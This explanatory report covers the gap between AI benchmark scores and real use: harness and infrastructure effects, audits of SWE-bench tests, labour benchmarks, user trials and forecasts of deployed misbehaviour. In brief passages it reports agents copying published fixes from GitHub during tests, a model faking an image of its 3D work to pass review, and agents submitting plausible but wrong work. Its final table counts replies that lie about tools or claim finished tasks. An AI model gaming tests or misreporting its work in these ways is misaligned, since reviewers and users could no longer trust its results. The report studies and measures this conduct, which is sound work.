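The computer that runs an agent's commands also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The experiment ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings for computing resources, from strict limits to no limits. Under the strict setting, the system shut down any task that exceeded its recommended allowance, even for a moment.

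Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this accounts for only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% without clearly improving the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Going from triple the allowance to no limits raised the success rate by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods it couldn't use before, such as installing large software packages. With less memory, some models working on one statistics task began by installing a standard set of packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

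The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

Infrastructure can also affect which tasks are included in a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

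Some benchmarks have since loosened their limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. This makes the score a better measure of what a model can do, but a firm that stops its agents after an hour may see worse performance than the score suggests. Sonnet 5 sometimes reached even the eight-hour limit, and used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5.

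### What a buyer can infer from a score in another harness

A deployed model can perform better or worse than its score if it runs in a different harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, so a buyer who relied on the standard score and then used Claude Code would have underestimated the model. The researchers also cite a score of 72% to 75% for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified in a harness built by its developer, xAI, compared with 58.6% in SWE-Agent. Anyone who planned to use SWE-Agent would have expected too much if they relied on xAI's figure.

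If the tested and deployed harnesses are both well-established coding tools, it is reasonable to start by assuming that scores will differ by up to about 5 points in either direction. The firm that expects to resolve 60% of its issues should then allow for 55% to 65% from the change of harness alone. The range should be wider for work outside coding, for a general-purpose harness, or for a model trained to work in one particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another.

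A small trial won't detect most harness effects on the pass rate. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that even 445 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The firm can learn more from the logs of failed runs. An engineer can easily count replies that stop mid-sentence, patches that don't apply and tasks that run out of memory, and can often fix these problems.

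The logs also show how a harness tends to fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. But when agents got stuck, those in the Goose harness usually stopped, while those in OpenHands-SDK more often submitted plausible but wrong work, which takes a reviewer longer to catch.

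A more expensive harness can also cause a shortfall that pass rates don't show. On the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in successes. A firm with a fixed budget could therefore afford far fewer attempts in Claude Code.

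## Audits of benchmarks and review by experts

A model's score can also change when someone judges the same work by a different standard. In several studies, experts reviewed code or answers that automatic tests had already scored. Other studies tested the same skill with new items to see whether a good score depended on the old ones.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether open-source projects would accept code that had passed SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 code changes that agents using GPT-5 and four Claude models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged into their main code.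 METR did not tell them who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. METR's published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged 22.7%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to 33.4% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points.

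On these averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of the passing changes before the adjustment and about 40% after it. METR summarises this as roughly half. If the adjusted gap applied to the firm that expected to resolve 60% of its issues, reviewers would accept fixes for about 36% of them.

The adjustment is less precise than it looks because METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 human changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points. A true rate of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and a rate of 81% would widen it to about 30. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would raise the acceptance rate for those changes and make the adjusted gap too large.

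The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures were due to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

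A firm might tolerate clumsy code that works. METR therefore also counted a change as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that led the field at release.

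### Leaked answers and faulty tests

METR assumed that changes that failed the tests were not valid fixes. Maintainers checked 31 of these changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. OpenAI found many more such errors when it examined the tasks that models failed most often.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of the original SWE-bench. Engineers had screened 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and leaked answers.

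The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the task description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task has tests for three bugs, although its description covers only one.

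These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the test, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. METR's finding of one issue in 27 is consistent with the 16% figure, because a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%.

An engineer who had never seen the hidden tests would struggle to score much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in September 2026, which means it failed only 15 tasks. If the tests had not changed, it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It could have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it had probably seen others in training.

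The benchmark's tasks come from public code that developers use to train their models. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task's description for some tasks. On another task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included details from the release notes of the software version that introduced the parameter.

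OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, but it did not report how many points this added. The audit therefore shows that published scores were inflated but does not measure the first bracket in the accounting above. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI also withheld its verdicts on individual tasks, which outsiders would need to recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra cites an earlier study of two simpler coding tests, in which performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Familiar problems may also be easier, so leaks may not explain the whole difference.

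OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review, by AI agents and a researcher, found 200 broken tasks and another, by human engineers, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for at most 70 of those 80.3 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests checked too little, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks.

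### What the repair of SWE-Bench Pro changed

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. The last column of the table shows whether each fault would tend to raise or lower a model's score.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
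| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

About 84% of these faults could make correct work fail, but they may not all have changed a result, because many of the repairs to grading software were precautions or affected only some runs.

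Engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they rewrote a faulty instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions and found that every earlier configuration had failed 18 of them. All the leading systems now solve 15. In one case, the old instructions had not told models to remove ".app" from an application's name, but the hidden test required it.

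The repair also stopped agents from looking up answers during the test. With internet access, one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, which make up 16% of the benchmark. Chance probably explains little of this drop, because in a separate repair by other researchers, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

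Fixing the tests raised scores, while blocking the leaks lowered them. On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra resolves 96.9%. Models may still remember fixes from training, which blocking internet access can't prevent. But the result also shows that failures on the old version had become misleading evidence of the best models' limits.

A firm shouldn't expect 99.4% on its own issues, because the repaired instructions state every behaviour the tests check. The repair made the benchmark a better measure of coding skill, but it also made the tasks even less like the sparse requests most developers write.

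Faulty scoring has also understated models' abilities outside coding. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks, including the problem statements, reference solutions and model responses. They attributed most of the audited answers marked wrong to bad questions, wrong reference solutions or grading errors. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines. The physicists also dropped questions they could not repair, so the two scores cover different sets of questions and regrading may not account for the full 31-point rise.

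### New test items and model rankings

Repairing a benchmark keeps most of its items. The best-known study to replace them all is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published by Benjamin Recht and colleagues in 2019. ImageNet tests whether models can identify what a photograph shows. The researchers collected new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and paid workers to label them under the original instructions.

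Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Their order barely changed. The top model came third on the new photographs, and the model in 64th place stayed there. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model that scored 80% on the old photographs would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 60% would score about 46%. The later, higher-scoring models tended to lose slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had fitted their methods too closely to the old test. When the researchers used only the easiest of the new photographs, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. They concluded that the new set was slightly harder, in ways that carefully copying the original procedure had not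 controlled.

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because scores often fail to carry over even between similar datasets. Researchers tested whether rankings carry over by building ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

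Tests of language models partly support this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded questions from existing benchmarks and found that most models became less accurate, though their ranking stayed largely the same. In coding, scores dropped sharply on the newer issues in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, which shows that a model's absolute score can be a very poor guide to its performance on new items.

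Models with similar scores can change places. GPT-5 trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by about one point on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks but overtook it on the private code. Two models also swapped places under RealSWE's sparser requests, after scoring about a point apart on the original ones. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. A buyer can use a ranking to rule out models that are far behind, but not to choose between two with nearly equal scores.

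Rankings on one kind of test can also be a worse guide to rankings on another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on practical language tasks, and found that a model's position typically differed by six or seven places. The models dated from 2022 to 2024, and only some had been trained to follow instructions.

That mixture fits a warning from Hardt. Developers train language models on different text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training happened to include more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. This helps a firm that plans to train a model on its own data, but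 a firm that will use the model as it comes still needs to know how well prepared the model already is for the task.

### Exam scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses different tasks and a different standard of judgement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built it from samples of completed work they bought from freelancers, plus a few projects from other sources. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

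An agent receives the brief and the files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues had found that a checklist wasn't enough, because a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional. The reviewers agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to limit leaks.

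In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists this result beside scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and the comparison shows how much performance on exams and on paid work can differ.

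| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about 10 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the exam but completed only one fewer project. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by 8.6 points and the share of successful projects rose by 23.4 points. Someone who followed only the exam would have missed most of the improvement in paid work. The difference between a model's exam score and its project completion rate isn't a shortfall in the sense used here, because there is no reason to expect the two to be equal.

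The best result on the Remote Labor Index doubled about four times in 13 months. That pace can't last long, since one more doubling would take it to 83%. But a buyer who still relied on the 2025 figure would badly underestimate current agents.

Changes to the test setup also contributed to the increase, alongside better models. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was running models in their developers' own coding harnesses, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. The center reports that the critic improved results but doesn't give scores for the same model with and without these changes, so their share of the increase is unknown.

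The center also tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that its average matched the human verdicts on four older agents, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. One reason for the gap is that a reviewer has to open the files in professional software, which AI agents still struggle to use. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a reviewer could only notice this by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so here too the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

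The agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken professionals longer, or slightly more often, which the half-life model described earlier would not have predicted. In mid-2026, models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

Even this benchmark leaves out much of what a job involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on it to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean AI could do all the work of a profession.

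Epoch AI has since tested models on its own recurring work, including graphic design and planning research projects, which requires them to gather context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the scoring criteria. In a later round with six models, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An agent can meet two-thirds of the criteria on every task without producing any work that an employer could use as it is.

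## Trials with people using the models

In many deployments, a person writes the request, reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. A benchmark scores only the model's output, but a randomised trial can measure what the person and the model achieve together. Researchers randomly choose who may use the model, or which tasks they may use it for, and compare the results. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, access to the model caused the difference.

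A benchmark estimates only how well a model performs alone. A trial compares the scores of people using the model with those of people working without it, which shows whether the model helps its users. If the researchers also test the model alone, they can measure how much performance is lost in use by subtracting the score of people using the model from the model's own score.

A model can perform as predicted and still slow its users down. Suppose an agent resolves 60% of a firm's issues, as predicted, and a developer needs an hour to fix an issue by hand. If the developer spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and redoes the failures from scratch, the average issue takes 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 64 minutes, and the firm would be faster without the agent.

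### Chatbots for medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. The Oxford-led trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions from the common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

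Three groups of participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the NHS site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

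A health service that expected users to match the models' 94.9% would have overestimated their score by at least 60 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which favours long answers because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

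### What got lost between the model and the user

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions named per participant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
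| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. About 26 points of the loss therefore came from conversations where the model never mentioned one, and at least another 34 came from conversations where it did but the user left it out of the final answer.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Vague requests also lower coding agents' scores, but a patient may not know which details matter. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

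Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks start from cases someone has already put into a usable form, and so skip the stage where patients describe their problem in their own words. Bean and colleagues compared their users' results with the models' scores on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

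Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real participants either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

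One likely reason is that a single model, GPT-4o, played every patient. In 26 of the 30 pairings of tested model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas people given the same scenario varied much more. GPT-4o is probably also better than most people at identifying important symptoms and recognising a good suggestion, even when told to act as if it had no medical knowledge. A developer who tests a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss much of the drop in performance that occurs with real users.

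### Experienced developers with AI tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied time saved rather than correct answers. In this METR trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks first, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the effect as:

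$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative *S* means that AI saves time. Before starting, the developers forecast −24%. Economics experts forecast −39%, and machine learning experts forecast −38%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers had expected about 46.

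The developers did not notice the slowdown. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. They forecast reasonably well which tasks would take longer, so their mistake about AI's effect was not simply due to being bad at judging time.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Agents working alone could often write the core of a fix for these projects but left out tests and documentation. Maintainers who reviewed benchmark solutions found much the same. The researchers did not expect the slowdown to apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

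The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones, which can handle far longer tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the study.

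Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Holding back these tasks lowers the estimate of how much time AI saves. For example, if AI cuts three of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 15 minutes each and the other seven to 57 minutes each, it saves 26% of the total time. If the developer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%.

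Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR therefore calls the data unreliable and is redesigning the study. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find a fair comparison group that works without it.

Surveys avoid that problem but rely on users' own judgement. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. They said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very useful. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiastic users may be over-represented.

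### A model that assisted clinicians in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they wrote them. It showed a green mark if it found no concerns, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could overrule it.

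Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of them remained.

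Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first version, released in 2024, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers found many cases where clinicians ignored correct advice. The second version ran automatically, but in the first month of the study it slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. That month, clinicians left about as many serious (red) alerts unresolved as the control group would have. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

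| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The model was the same in both periods, so someone who had seen only the first month might have blamed the model for a weak result. The study can't show how much coaching the staff helped, because Penda improved the software at around the same time and the intervals for the two periods overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Because the doctors rated written records, part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

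A larger test of patient outcomes followed in 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and again assigned the tool to clinicians at random. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was also consistent with no effect.

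The trial had too few failures to detect a small benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up on their own. Even much better decisions might therefore change few outcomes.

Clinicians also used only some of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

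### How often people and models do better together

AI helps people in most experiments, so the Oxford result is unusually poor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people working alone.

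However, in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI on its own, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That figure probably overstates the loss a little, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours a score raised by chance. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

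Whether people using an AI do worse than the AI alone seems to depend on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, in which the combination beat both people and AI alone when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a 2024 trial, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A model's own score is therefore likely to overestimate its users' results most where the model is furthest ahead of them.

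People can still gain a lot from a stronger model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students' medical training may have helped them describe the cases and judge the model's answers, but novices can benefit too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models did far better on computer-based biology questions than those with only the internet.

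Users can outperform the model they are using. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a model and a source document. They scored higher than the model alone at every model size tested, probably because they could check its answers against the document.

### Why a trial result may not carry over

Trials are slow, so the models tested are often old by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, so even their October 2026 analysis mostly describes earlier models.

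A newer model may not give its users better results. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so better medical knowledge could have added at most about 5 points to that score. Users would gain more from a model that asked about missing symptoms and explained which of its suggestions was most likely. Current models may do this better, but a higher exam score would not show that they do.

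Users also change as they gain experience. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid some errors before the tool flagged them. A short trial would miss part of that benefit, as well as any harm from people losing skills they no longer practise. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

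Poor results from people using a model may also be due more to the interface than to the model. Bean and colleagues gave people a general chat window, and a product that began with a doctor's standard questions might have obtained some of the missing information. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task and when the AI explained its answers, although other differences between the experiments could account for this.

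A firm can test its product with its own staff, but a small trial will detect only large effects. Even with 246 tasks, the results of METR's first trial were consistent with a slowdown anywhere from 2% to 39%.

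## Records from deployed systems

Records of ordinary use seldom come with a forecast. One exception is a study OpenAI published in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often they did.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that people had with the model currently in use. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one in its conversation. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language-model grader checks each reply against a fixed list of misbehaviours. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, the researchers forecast the same rate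 for the released model. After the release, they run the same grader on the model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories on the list, 11 concern content, such as sexual material or harassment, and 9 concern conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task when it isn't done. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, API customers and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore describe consumer chat and are weak evidence about a firm's agents.

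The main forecasts for GPT-5.4 also came later than the paper's title suggests. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. By then the model was already in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The researchers applied the method to the earlier releases in retrospect.

### How close the forecasts came

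OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts differed from the observed rate by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two and 19 were within a factor of five. The table gives six of these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
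|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

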